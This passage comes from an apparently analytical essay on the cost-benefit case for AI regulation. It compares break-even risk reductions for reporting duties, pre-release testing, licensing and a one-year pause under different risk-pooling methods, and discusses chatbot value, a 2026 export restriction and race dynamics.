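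Shulman and Thornley directly estimate the risk reduction from a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a low value of $7 million each, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion, well above the package's cost.

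That calculation doesn't use a pooled risk, but a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is plausible only if the risk is large enough. Shulman and Thornley put the risk at 1.85% for the decade, using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, and cite the AI researchers' 5% median among their evidence. The package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points, which is about 3% of 1.85%. If the risk were 0.1%, the package would have to remove 62% of it to break even, and if the risk were below 0.062%, even eliminating it would not be enough.

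### Reporting, testing, licensing and a pause

Proposed AI rules range from paperwork to a halt in development, and their costs differ by a factor of thousands. The next table gives an illustrative cost for each type of measure to show how this range affects how much the pooling method matters.

For reporting duties, it uses $193 million a year for ten years. US federal agencies generally have to carry out a cost-benefit analysis when a rule may require others to spend more than $193 million in any one year. For pre-release testing, it uses $10 billion, the most that Shulman and Thornley expect a decade of AI safety and governance to cost. Licensing is the $100 billion rule discussed earlier.

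The cost of a one-year pause is harder to estimate. Suppose the pause cut that year's growth from 5%, LEAP's forecast if AI progress is rapid, to 2%, and output stayed 3% lower for the next ten years. The United States would then lose about $0.9 trillion of output a year, or roughly $9 trillion in total.

| Measure | Assumed cost | Share of the risk it must remove: linear pool | Geometric pool | Extremized from 50% |
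|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | $1.9 billion | 0.001% or less | 0.01% | 32% |
| Pre-release testing | $10 billion | 0.003% to 0.005% | 0.05% | Impossible |
| Licensing | $100 billion | 0.03% to 0.05% | 0.5% | Impossible |
| One-year pause | $9 trillion | 2% to 5% | 44% | Impossible |

The linear and geometric columns differ by the same ratio for every measure, but the difference matters more for some measures than for others. Anyone who thinks reporting duties help at all will probably expect them to remove more than one ten-thousandth of the risk, so both pools support them. A pause could easily remove between 5% and 44% of the risk, in which case the choice of pool determines whether it is worth its cost. Discounting makes the choice of pool matter for more measures. At a 7% discount rate, licensing would have to remove about 2.6% of the risk to be worth its cost under the geometric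 pool.

Licensing could also cost far more than $100 billion if it kept useful systems off the market. LEAP's median expert thinks American chatbot users would have to be paid about $450 a month on average to give up AI. At that rate, a rule that cut off a million users for a year would cost them $5.4 billion, though a rule that only delayed the newest model would cost much less.

On June 12, 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both models were already available, so this didn't count as restricting a first release. LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict a model's first release on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters who expect this sooner pointed to powers under Article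 93 of the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026.

A pause is worth its price only if it makes people safer, and it might not. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out the comparison for a single month. Safety researchers learn something during the month, which reduces later dangers, but people remain exposed to the AI systems that already exist. The month is worthwhile if

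rate of learning × later danger that learning can reduce > danger from existing systems during the month

A long pause is worth less per month than a short one. At a learning rate of 10% a month, a twelve-month pause is worth about seven months at the initial rate. Changing the pooling method would usually scale the dangers on both sides of the inequality by a similar factor. It would then affect whether the extra safety from a pause is worth $9 trillion, but not whether the pause makes people safer.

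The result also depends on what other countries do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest when the cost of losing control of a superintelligent AI exceeds the expected benefits of building it first. It also quotes the American Enterprise Institute's objection that a country that stopped alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". If rivals carried on and took the same risks, a pause by one country might remove almost none of the danger, and then it wouldn't be worth its cost even on the linear pool's estimate.
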